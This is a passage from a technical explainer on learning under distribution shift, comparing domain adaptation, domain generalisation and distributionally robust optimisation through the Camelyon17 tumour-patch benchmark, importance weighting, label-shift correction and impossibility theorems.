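# Domain adaptation, domain generalisation and distributionally robust learning: three routes to accuracy under distribution shift

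## What are the three approaches, and what does each need to know?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. The labelled training data come from the source domain, and the model has to work in the target domain. Three main approaches aim to keep a model accurate when the two differ. Unsupervised domain adaptation adds unlabelled data from the target domain. Domain generalisation uses labelled data from several domains to train a model for a domain not seen in training. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts with a set of distributions the model might face and trains it for the worst of them. Ordinary training on pooled data is the baseline for all three, and it is surprisingly hard to beat in benchmark tests.

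### A tumour classifier in a new hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which a shift of this kind arises naturally. One of them, Camelyon17, consists of small square patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Pathologists marked where breast cancer had spread, and the model must decide whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply about 302,000 training patches. A fourth supplies patches to help choose the training settings, and the fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive.

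A standard image network correctly classified 93.2% of held-back patches from the three training hospitals, but only 70.3% of patches from the fifth hospital. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give 50%. The held-back patches came from the same thirty slides as the training patches, which probably raises the 93.2% slightly. The 70.3% is an average over ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

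Laboratories dye tissue to make the cells visible, and each does it slightly differently. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which these staining differences were the main source of variation between hospitals, though scanners and patients differ too. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that newer models still encode which hospital an image came from. They examined 20 large networks pretrained on pathology images. From each network's internal representation of a Camelyon patch, they predicted the hospital with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each hospital) between 0.91 and 1.00. A model could misuse this information, but it can also encode the hospital without relying on it, so this finding alone does not show that the networks fail in new places.

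### What ordinary training guarantees

Write $x$ for an input, such as a patch, and $y$ for its label. A domain is then a joint distribution $P(x,y)$. For a model $h$ and a loss function $\ell$ that scores its mistakes, the risk is the expected loss:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

Nobody can compute this quantity, because nobody knows $P$. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the formal name for ordinary training, replaces it with the average loss over the $n$ training examples and picks the model for which that average is lowest:

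$$\hat h = \arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the collection of models under consideration. If the examples come from several domains, plain ERM pools them and ignores which domain each came from.

The substitution has a solid justification, within limits. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give the textbook result for a finite $\mathcal H$. Let $e(h)$ be a classifier's true error rate and $\hat e(h)$ its error rate on the training sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

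$$e(h)\ \le\ \hat e(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million candidate classifiers, 10,000 independent examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.03. The true error is then at most about three percentage points higher than the training error, and this limit shrinks as the sample grows.

But the "true" error in this bound is the error on the distribution that produced the sample. The bound rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its own expected value. The average error on patches from the three training hospitals has an expected value equal to the error rate at those hospitals, which may differ from the rate at the fifth. More patches from the training hospitals therefore give a more precise estimate of the error there, but they imply nothing about the fifth without an assumption about how the hospitals resemble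 each other. Each of the three approaches adds a different assumption.

### Four ways for the data to mislead

A joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The usual classification of shifts asks which factor changes and which stays the same.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. A hospital that uses a stronger dye sends darker patches, but a pathologist would give the same tissue the same label. Changing only the scanner can also affect a model. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices. The models' ability to rank cases stayed largely stable, but their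 calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, varied with the scanner.

A model that had learned $P(y\mid x)$ exactly for every possible input would lose accuracy under the shift only if hard cases became more common. Real models learn it well only where they have seen plenty of data. Differences in dyes and scanners can also change $P(y\mid x)$ itself. If a certain shade of purple means crowded nuclei in one laboratory and healthy tissue in another, the same pixels call for different answers. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) treats this kind of situation, where the inputs undergo an unknown distortion, as a separate case.

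Under **label shift**, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, the class frequencies $P(y)$ change while the appearance of each class, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose that half the training patches contain tumour, but only a tenth of the new hospital's patches do because it screens mostly healthy people. A patch with an 80% chance of tumour in training has odds of 4 to 1. The new frequencies multiply those odds by one ninth, which lowers the chance to about 31%. Label shift therefore normally changes $P(y\mid x)$, whereas a method built for covariate shift assumes that $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same.

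**Posterior drift** is a change between domains in the probability of a label given the input, $P(y\mid x)$, that is not due only to a change in how common each class is. Pathologists at one hospital might mark a few stray cancer cells as tumour where those at another would not. Many writers call this concept shift, but Kouw and Loog reserve that name for cases in which $P(x)$ stays the same. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) use "posterior drift" for the wider case in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, and find it common in language data, where annotators disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. Unlabelled slides cannot reveal such a change, because they look the same however pathologists label them. Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to it is impossible without labels from the target domain.

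A **spurious correlation** is a link between a feature and the label that holds in training but weakens or reverses elsewhere. Grisi and colleagues describe how this could happen in pathology: one institution contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones, and a model uses the first institution's stain as a sign of cancer. If 90% of hospital A's patches contain tumour and 10% of hospital B's do, and each hospital supplies half the data, the rule "A's stain means tumour" is right 90% of the time. At a new hospital that uses A's dye and has as many tumour patches as normal ones, the same rule is right half the time. Cell shape may have predicted the label equally well at all three hospitals. If so, the disease itself did not change, and the model failed because it used the stain instead of cell shape.

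The factorisation helps to rule out explanations for the drop in Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues balanced the patches so that each hospital has as many with tumour as without. Class frequencies therefore do not differ between hospitals, and a hospital's stain alone does not predict the label. The most likely remaining cause is a change in how the tissue looks, though differences in annotation may play a minor part. Most real shifts mix several kinds. Kouw and Loog warn that, in the general case, learning will often be impossible unless the domains are related in a way that a method can exploit.

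### Overlap of supports

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. Much of the theory of adaptation requires the target's support to lie inside the source's, so that every kind of input the model will meet has some chance of appearing in the training data. Importance weighting makes the reason plain. Under covariate shift, the risk on the target equals a weighted risk on the source:

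$$R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}\left[\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\right].$$

For example, slides might have pale, medium or dark stains, with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% in the source and 10%, 30% and 60% in the target. The weights, target share divided by source share, are then one sixth, 1 and 6, and training on the weighted examples imitates training on the target. If the source has no dark slides, the weight for a dark slide has a zero in its denominator and there are no dark examples to weight. Two classifiers that agree on pale and medium slides but disagree on every dark one then have the same source risk, so no amount of source data can distinguish them.

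Overlapping supports may not be enough in practice. Kouw and Loog give the example of a source that follows a bell curve with variance 1 and a target that follows a wider one with the same centre. Both curves cover the whole number line, so the supports coincide. Yet once the target's variance exceeds 2, the variance of the weights is infinite, and in practice one or two extreme examples dominate the training. In the three-shades example, a tenth of the source data already carries six tenths of the total weight.

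The overlap condition is even harder to apply literally to raw images. No patch from the fifth hospital matches one from the other four pixel for pixel, and a new dye may make all of the fifth hospital's patches differ from anything in the training set. If overlap holds at all, it holds only in a more abstract description of the image, such as the shapes and arrangement of the cells.

### The three problems side by side

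Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, classify the fields by what target data the learner can see. Transfer learning uses labelled target examples, domain adaptation uses unlabelled ones, and domain generalisation uses none. DRO fits less easily into this classification because it starts with a choice of which distributions to guard against.

| Approach | What the learner gets | What it tries to minimise | What it must assume |
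|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Labelled examples, pooled | Average loss on the training distribution | The target has the same distribution |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples | $R_T(h)$, the risk on one fixed target | A known link between source and target labels, such as covariate shift with overlap, or label shift |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled examples from domains $D_1,\dots,D_N$ | $\mathbb{E}_{D}[R_D(h)]$, the average risk over new domains | The new domain belongs to the same family, and $N$ domains are enough to show how the family varies |
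| DRO | Labelled examples and an ambiguity set $\mathcal U$ | $\max_{Q\in\mathcal U} R_Q(h)$, the largest risk in the set | The target lies in $\mathcal U$ |

**Adaptation aims at one fixed target.** The fifth hospital supplies its slides without annotations, and the model only has to work there. Such data often exist. The full Camelyon17 collection has 1,000 slides, of which only 50 carry tumour annotations, and Koh and colleagues note that the other 950 could serve as unlabelled data. Unlabelled slides provide the target's $P(x)$ but no direct information about its $P(y\mid x)$. This is why adaptation depends so heavily on the assumption in the last column, and why the guarantees that theorists have proved for adaptation are conditional.

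**Domain generalisation aims for accuracy on a new domain related to the training domains.** Zhu and colleagues assume that $N$ training domains and the test domain are drawn independently from a distribution over domains, and that labelled examples are then drawn within each. Camelyon17 has about 302,000 training patches, but they come from only three hospitals, so its sample of domains has size three. Koh and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that the test domains be absent from training and resemble the training domains. This avoids the doubtful assumption that hospitals are drawn at random, but leaves "resemble" undefined.

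Zhu and colleagues also note that domain generalisation is closely related to adaptation from several sources. Both use the same training data, but adaptation aims to minimise the risk on a particular target, whereas generalisation aims to minimise the expected risk over future targets drawn at random.

**DRO aims at the worst member of a set.** If the target does lie in the ambiguity set $\mathcal U$, its risk cannot exceed the largest risk in the set, so a model with a low worst-case risk is safe by construction. The difficulty moves into the choice of $\mathcal U$. A small set may miss the target, and a large one makes the model guard against distributions that will never occur. One option is to include everything within some distance of the training distribution. Another is group DRO, in which the learner knows which predefined group each training example belongs to, say which hospital,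 and $\mathcal U$ contains every mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_g q_g P_g:\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\}.$$

The risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the groups' risks, and an average never exceeds its largest term. The worst mixture therefore puts all its weight on the worst group, so group DRO minimises $\max_g R_{P_g}(h)$. The guarantee does not cover a hospital whose data are not a mixture of the training hospitals' data, because its distribution is outside the set.

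The three approaches have different aims, so the best classifier for one may not be the best for another. Suppose, as an invented example, that classifier A misclassifies 4%, 6% and 20% of patches from three kinds of hospital, and classifier B misclassifies 10%, 11% and 12%. If a new hospital is equally likely to be of each kind, A is better for domain generalisation because its average error is 10%, against 11% for B. B is better for group DRO because its highest error is 12%, against 20% for A. For adaptation, the choice depends on the target hospital, because A is better for a hospital of the first kind and B for one of the third.

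### Where the names come from

Domain adaptation grew out of older work on biased samples. Statisticians and social scientists had long studied what happens when some people are more likely than others to enter a survey. Kouw and Loog give the example of a researcher who stands on the main square and asks whether the city is overpopulated. The answers come mostly from people who live in the crowded centre, and reweighting them can correct the imbalance. Machine-learning researchers adopted these tools to serve one other specific population rather than to generalise to everyone. For example, they might use data from adults to diagnose heart disease in infants. Their field became part of transfer learning, in which the source and target may differ even in the type of input or the set of labels. Domain adaptation is the branch in which only the distributions differ.

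Domain generalisation began with a 2011 paper by Blanchard and co-authors. Zhu and colleagues trace its motivation to the task of automatically sorting cells into types using flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that measures cells one at a time. Blanchard's predictor used each example's features and the distribution of unlabelled examples from the same domain. Most later work moved to computer vision and dropped that second input, so the model now usually receives a single image and has to classify it without information about its origin.

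DRO comes from operations research, the mathematics of planning under constraints. A shopkeeper who knows only the mean and variance of demand can choose the stock level that does best against the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. Machine learning uses the same approach to choose a model's parameters. The survey *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) places DRO among the methods that change the training objective, separate from those that change the features or the model. It also treats domain adaptation as a special case of out-of-distribution generalisation in which the learner has some prior knowledge of the test distribution.

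### Measures of success

Average out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on data from the target, or the mean of that share over several targets. It suits adaptation and generalisation. Worst-group accuracy, which suits group DRO, is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The two can differ widely. On a WILDS dataset for classifying land use in satellite images, Koh and colleagues report a model with 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa. The 32.8% is the model's worst-region accuracy, and an average over a test set with few African images would barely reflect it.

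Leave-one-domain-out testing estimates how well a method performs in unseen domains. The experimenter trains on all domains but one, tests on the one left out, repeats this for each domain and averages the results. Testing on a single held-out domain can mislead. In Camelyon17, the same ERM models scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, though part of the difference is because Koh and colleagues stopped training when accuracy at the fourth was highest. Leaving out each of the five hospitals in turn gives five results, which is still little evidence for claims about hospitals in general.

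A model may score poorly in the target because the target is harder, rather than because of the shift. Koh and colleagues give the example of models that count wheat heads in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, and crowded heads are difficult to tell apart whatever the training data. Researchers can account for this by testing the model against an oracle, which was trained with labels from the target, on the same target data. The gap between their scores is the loss that a better method might recover.

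A proper oracle needs as many labelled target examples as the source provides, and these seldom exist. For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues instead moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points, and one slide probably understates the gain from full access to the hospital's labels. But both tests used the same nine slides, so the slides' difficulty cannot explain the twelve-point difference.

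## When does unlabelled target data make a guarantee possible?

Unlabelled target data can be used to estimate $P(x)$ but not $P(y\mid x)$, so any guarantee for adaptation needs an assumption that connects the target's labels to the source's. Covariate shift and label shift are the two assumptions that lead to explicit corrections.

### Importance weighting under covariate shift

Let $L_h(x)$ be the expected loss of a classifier $h$ at input $x$, averaged over the labels that $x$ can have. Under covariate shift this quantity is the same in both domains, so the target risk is

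$$R_T(h)=\int P_T(x)\,L_h(x)\,dx=\int P_S(x)\,\frac{P_T(x)}{P_S(x)}\,L_h(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_S}[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)],$$

with $w(x)=P_T(x)/P_S(x)$. The middle step multiplies and divides by $P_S(x)$, which is where the overlap condition comes in. The labels come entirely from the source, and the unlabelled target data serve only to determine $w$. The learner multiplies each training loss by its weight and minimises the average. As Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, point out, this weighted average is unbiased: over many repeated samples, its mean equals the target risk.

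An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 source patches have a dark stain and 900 a pale one, while 90% of the target's patches are dark. Each dark patch gets the weight $0.9/0.1=9$ and each pale patch $0.1/0.9=1/9$. The usual measure of the cost is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{100\cdot 81+900/81}\approx 123.$$

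The learner's 1,000 labels are worth about as much as 123 labels from the target. That is close to the number of dark patches, which carry nine tenths of the total weight. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, express this effective sample size as a fraction of the sample, here 12.3%, and show that the fraction approaches $1/\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$ as the sample grows.

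The same second moment, $\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]$, appears in the guarantee. Take one classifier fixed in advance, a loss between 0 and 1, and weights that never exceed $M$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Cortes and colleagues prove,

$$R_T(h)\ \le\ \hat R_w(h)+\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}_S[w^2]\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat R_w(h)$ is the weighted average loss on the $n$ training examples. In the stain example $M$ is 9 and the second moment is 8.11, so for $\delta=0.05$ the margin is about 24 percentage points. With 1,000 labelled patches from the target itself, the same formula would give about 8. A matching lower bound also grows with the second moment, so a better proof could not remove this dependence.

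Maia Polo and Vicente prove that, in the limit of large samples, adding a feature cannot increase the effective sample size. If several features shift independently, the second moments of their weights multiply. A second feature that also goes from 10% to 90% would reduce the 123 examples to about 15, and a third would leave about two. Maia Polo and Vicente therefore recommend selecting or compressing features before weighting. However, dropping a feature that affects the label can violate the covariate shift assumption on which the method depends.

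Weights may also have no upper limit. Cortes and colleagues tested this on points in a plane, drawing source and target each from a pair of bell-shaped clusters. When the source clusters had 0.3 times the spread of the target clusters, the weighted method's error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples. At 0.75 times the spread, the method learned fairly quickly. The weights' second moment is finite once this ratio exceeds about 0.71, the same condition as in Kouw and Loog's example of two bell curves, but stated for spread instead of variance. Cortes and colleagues prove that a finite second moment is enough for a guarantee, but halving the guarantee's margin takes about six times as much data, compared with four times for bounded weights.

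All these results treat the weights as known, but in practice the learner has to estimate them. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* reports that estimating $P_T(x)$ and $P_S(x)$ separately and dividing tends to work poorly, because estimating a density is itself hard. *Lecture 3*, from a short course on transfer learning (Feng and Tian, 2024), adds that dividing by an estimated density can inflate the error, and that the ratio may be much simpler than either density. Kernel mean matching avoids estimating the densities by choosing weights that make the source average match the target average on a very rich set of features.

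Errors in the weights add to the target risk in proportion to their average size. Feng and Tian present a result by Kpotufe for a ratio that is bounded and changes smoothly with the input. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the error of the estimated weights shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+d)}$ for $d$ features. Halving this bound takes 8 times as much data with one feature and about 4,000 times as much with ten. A raw image has thousands of pixels, so weighting images requires a compact description of them first.

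### Recovering class frequencies under label shift

Covariate shift is often the wrong assumption for diagnosis. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients have the disease. Months later, in January, the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia presumably still looks the same on an X-ray but has become more common, which is label shift. Reweighting by input would miss the resulting rise in the probability of pneumonia given, say, a cough.

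The correction for label shift uses the classifier's own mistakes. A classifier sees only $x$, so if tumours look the same in both domains, it flags the same share of them in both. The same holds for normal tissue. Labelled source data, held back from training, therefore provide error rates that still apply in the target. Suppose that the classifier flags 90% of tumour patches (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80% of normal ones (its specificity), and that it flags 34% of the target's patches. If $\pi$ is the unknown share of tumour patches in the target, then

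$$0.34=0.9\,\pi+0.2\,(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{0.34-0.2}{0.9-0.2}=0.2.$$

The true share is 20%, because 16 of the 34 percentage points are false alarms. The correction can also raise the estimate. If the pneumonia model catches half of all cases and flags 0.1% of patients at the original rate, its false-alarm rate must be about 0.05%. The 5% it flags in January then means that about 10% of patients have pneumonia.

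With more than two classes, the calculation becomes a set of linear equations. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of source examples that belong to class $j$ and that the classifier assigns to class $i$. This table is the confusion matrix. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of target examples that the classifier assigns to class $i$, and $w_j$ the frequency of class $j$ in the target divided by its frequency in the source. Then $\mu=Cw$, and so

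$$w=C^{-1}\mu.$$

In the tumour example, if half the source patches contain tumour, the weights are $0.2/0.5=0.4$ for tumour and $0.8/0.5=1.6$ for normal tissue. The learner can retrain with these weights or use them to adjust the classifier's probabilities.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones if label shift holds, every class in the target occurs in the source, and $C$ is invertible. For two classes, invertibility means only that the classifier flags positives and negatives at different rates. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but a weak one magnifies errors in the flagged share. The example above divides by 0.7, so an error of one percentage point in that share becomes 1.4 points in $\pi$. If sensitivity and specificity were both 55%, the divisor would be 0.1 and the same error would become ten points.

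A classifier for a rare disease may never predict the disease, which makes $C$ impossible to invert. It may still give the disease a higher probability for sick patients than for healthy ones, and a matrix built from probabilities instead of predicted classes can use that difference. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) defines such a matrix, whose entries are the average probability the predictor gives to class $i$ on examples of class $j$.

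The main alternative is maximum likelihood. It starts from the source's class frequencies, adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match, averages them over the target to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes the two methods as the state of the art for correcting an already trained classifier. It also notes that the classifier's probabilities on the target must be reasonably accurate, a requirement that later work rarely mentions. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) likewise treats good calibration as crucial for maximum likelihood but not for the confusion matrix method.

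Small samples are a problem for both. With 100 target patches, the flagged share of 34% has a standard error of nearly five points, so a rough 95% range for the tumour rate runs from 7% to 33%. This range leaves out uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. Li and colleagues used estimated weights, without allowing for their uncertainty, to build prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to include the true one 90% of the time. With 100 source and 100 target examples, the sets included the true label clearly less than 90% of the time, although the weights were right on average.

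To address this, they compute a confidence interval for every entry of $C$ and $\mu$ and keep all the weights compatible with some choice of values inside those intervals. They prove that a list of linear inequalities describes this set exactly, so standard software can find the smallest and largest possible weight for each class. The guarantee holds at any sample size, and the resulting weight intervals are never wider than those of an earlier method that solved the equations with intervals in place of numbers. On five datasets of text, images and driving scenes, they were consistently narrower.

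This method doesn't help if the classes look different in the target. In Camelyon17, the classifier makes many more mistakes at the fifth hospital although the tumour rate is the same, so its confusion matrix has changed. Unless the extra mistakes cancelled out, the method would estimate a change in the tumour rate when there was none. Unlabelled data can sometimes reveal this error. Under label shift, the target's inputs must be a mixture of the source's classes, so slides in a colour that no source hospital used would show that the assumption is false. The covariate shift assumption can't be checked this way because it allows the distribution of inputs to change in any way.

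### A bound for other shifts

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that requires neither covariate shift nor label shift. Let $e_S(h)$ and $e_T(h)$ be a classifier's error rates in the source and the target. For two classes and every classifier $h$ in the collection $\mathcal H$,

$$e_T(h)\ \le\ e_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T)+\lambda.$$

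**The source error** $e_S(h)$ is the part that ordinary training reduces, and labelled source data are enough to estimate it.

**The divergence** measures how differently the two domains' inputs look to classifiers in $\mathcal H$. Take any two classifiers and compare how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. Half the divergence is the largest such difference:

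$$\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\big|\,P_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-P_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\,\big|.$$

This expression contains no true labels, so unlabelled data are enough to estimate it, with an extra term for sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. Checking all pairs is usually infeasible, so Ben-David and colleagues trained a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best such classifier mislabels 30% of the source inputs and 30% of the target inputs, the estimate of half the divergence is $1-(0.3+0.3)=0.4$. Apart from sampling error, this method can underestimate the true value but not overestimate it.

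**The joint error** $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ achieves on the two domains:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\,[\,e_S(h)+e_T(h)\,].$$

It is small if one classifier does well in both domains, and large if what works in one fails in the other.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. Wherever $h$ errs in the target, either $h^*$ errs too or the two disagree, so $e_T(h)$ is at most $e_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most half the divergence. They can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their rate of disagreement in the source is at most $e_S(h)+e_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

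Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without target labels, because it contains $e_T(h^*)$. Ben-David and colleagues note that a learner with enough target labels to estimate it well would not need to adapt a source classifier. They tested the theory by classifying Amazon product reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and assumed that $\lambda$ was negligible there. A single good classifier probably exists for all products, because words of praise are positive whether the review is about a book or a saucepan. This is a judgement about language that unlabelled reviews could not have confirmed.

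In the same experiments, with clothing reviews as the target and book or DVD reviews as the source, the divergence estimate alone was well above one half, so the bound allowed more errors than random guessing would make. The divergence was still useful for ranking sources, because those further from the target by this measure led to higher target error. The numbers would be no better for medical images. Grisi and colleagues could recognise the hospital almost perfectly using features from pathology networks, and a classifier that accurate puts half the divergence near its maximum of 1. Feature alignment tries to shrink this term by training a network whose features look alike in both domains, but we cannot tell from the unlabelled data how this changes $\lambda$.

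### Two targets that look the same

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no algorithm without target labels can avoid the unmeasurable term, even under covariate shift and however much source data and unlabelled target data it has. Covariate shift together with a small divergence is not enough to guarantee success, and neither is covariate shift together with a small $\lambda$.

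Their examples use inputs between 0 and 1 and simple threshold classifiers, which assign label 1 to every input below some number $t$ and label 0 to the rest.

In Example 6, the source inputs are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, all with label 0. The target inputs are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, all with label 1. Covariate shift holds because no input occurs in both domains, so no input changes its label. A threshold at 0 is always right in the source and always wrong in the target. Half the divergence is 1/3 and $\lambda$ is 5/6. With a finer spacing of 0.01, half the divergence falls to about 0.04, but $\lambda$ rises to about 0.98. Threshold classifiers can then barely distinguish the two sets of inputs, but one that is perfect on the source still gets almost every target input wrong.

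Examples 7 and 8 concern reweighting. The source inputs are spread evenly over the whole interval, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The target inputs are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which errs only on inputs above 0.9, for a source error of 10%. A threshold at 1 would err on everything between 0.7 and 0.9, for a source error of 20%.

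Reweighting gives source inputs above 0.9 a weight of 10 and all others a weight of 0. The remaining inputs all have label 1, so the reweighted learner moves its threshold to 1. Whether this helps depends on the target labels, which are all 1 in Example 7 and all 0 in Example 8.

| | Example 7 | Example 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Target labels | All 1 | All 0 |
| Half the divergence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
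| Target error after ordinary training on the source | 1 | 0 |
| Target error after reweighting | 0 | 1 |

The learner receives the same labelled source examples and the same unlabelled target inputs in both cases, but reweighting turns complete failure into complete success in one case and does the reverse in the other.

Example 8 violates covariate shift, which importance weighting assumes, because inputs above 0.9 have label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. The proof of the theorem restores covariate shift by using the alternating points of Example 6. Between 0.9 and 1, the source now contains only the odd points of a fine grid, all with label 1, and the target contains only the even points. The even points could all have label 1 or all have label 0. Both possible targets satisfy covariate shift, since neither changes the label of any input in the source. In both, $\lambda$ is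 at most about 0.2, and narrowing the target's interval makes it arbitrarily small.

At each target input, any classifier is right about one of the two possible targets and wrong about the other, so its two error rates add up to 1 and at least one of them is one half or more. Since the data are the same in both cases, the algorithm cannot distinguish the two targets. Therefore, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is one of the two targets on which the algorithm does no better than coin-tossing at least half the time. The theorem about small divergence has the same proof, using the points of Example 6 and two targets labelled all 1 and all 0.

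As the earlier bound shows, a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are together enough for ordinary training on the source to succeed, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing. But these theorems are worst-case results. They show that every algorithm fails on some target, not that real targets are like this, and tissue is unlikely to have labels that alternate between neighbouring points. They do show that any guarantee must include an assumption that rules such targets out.

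### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

**Overlap with bounded weights** is one such assumption. If covariate shift holds and no weight exceeds $B$, the weighting identity gives

$$R_T(h)=\mathbb{E}_S[w(x)\,\ell(h(x),y)]\ \le\ B\,R_S(h).$$

If the weights never exceed 9, a classifier with a source error of 1% has a target error of at most 9%. This bound does not apply to the alternating points, because the source never contains the target's inputs. Ben-David and colleagues remark that giving each missing point a tiny probability in the source would make no essential difference. The source would then technically overlap with the target, but the weights would be enormous and a sample of realistic size would contain none of those points, so overlap helps little without a limit on the weights.

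Bounded weights can also give a much better guarantee than the divergence. In *Lecture 2* from the same course, Feng and Tian (2024) describe a source spread evenly between 0 and 2 and a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a true threshold at one half. Half the divergence is 0.5, so the earlier bound cannot guarantee a target error below 50%. But because no weight exceeds 2, the target error is at most twice the source error, and ordinary training drives both to zero.

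But the limit has to be small relative to the source error. In Example 7, the largest weight is 10 and the best threshold has a source error of 10%, so the inequality allows a target error of 100%, which is the threshold's actual target error.

**Smoothness** means that similar inputs have similar labels, which rules out the alternating pattern and makes a labelled patch evidence about similar patches. Without it, even a valid covariate-shift assumption may not help, because two samples of real images will hardly ever share an input. Feng and Tian's *Lecture 3* reports a result of this kind by Ma and co-authors for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth functions. The method can control the target error if the true function belongs to the smooth family and the weights are bounded. Wang later obtained a guarantee with unbounded weights by pseudo-labelling, which uses a model's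 own predictions in place of the missing target labels. Smoothness helps less with target inputs that are far from every source input, such as slides in an entirely new colour.

**A correctly specified model** can make weighting unnecessary. A model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true $P(y\mid x)$ exactly. Under covariate shift, those parameters are right in both domains, so learning them from the source is enough. The threshold classifier in Example 7 is not correctly specified because it cannot assign label 0 to a band in the middle, so the best threshold depends on where the data lie. A classifier with two adjustable boundaries could learn the source's rule exactly and would make no errors in the target.

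Ge and co-authors turned this into a theorem in 2024, which Feng and Tian present. For a correctly specified model, ordinary maximum likelihood on the source has an excess target risk of at most about

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of source examples. The matrices $I_S$ and $I_T$ measure how much one example from each domain reveals about the parameters. The risk is high if the target depends on a parameter about which the source reveals little.

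If the true relationship is a straight line through the origin, ordinary least squares can work where importance weighting fails. Suppose the source inputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and the target inputs follow one with standard deviation 10. Cortes and colleagues use these two curves as a case where importance weighting fails, because a few extreme points receive nearly all the weight. Least squares still works, and its error falls steadily as the data grow. However, the target's squared inputs are on average 100 times larger, so 10,000 source examples are only as useful as about 100 target examples. If the relationship bends outside the range of the source data, the guarantee no longer holds, and a good fit within that range doesn't reveal the problem.

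Unlabelled target data can help check only the first of these conditions, by showing whether the target's inputs lie where the source has plenty of examples. Even a few target labels make it possible to begin testing whether the same input still has the same label.

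## Do feature alignment and self-training raise target accuracy?

Deep adaptation methods rely on the fact that a neural network builds its own description of each input. Write the network as $h(g(x))$, where $g$ turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and $h$ turns the features into a prediction. Nobody can change the fifth hospital's slides, but training can change $g$ and so make the two domains look more alike to $h$. Many methods do this by adding a second term to the ordinary loss:

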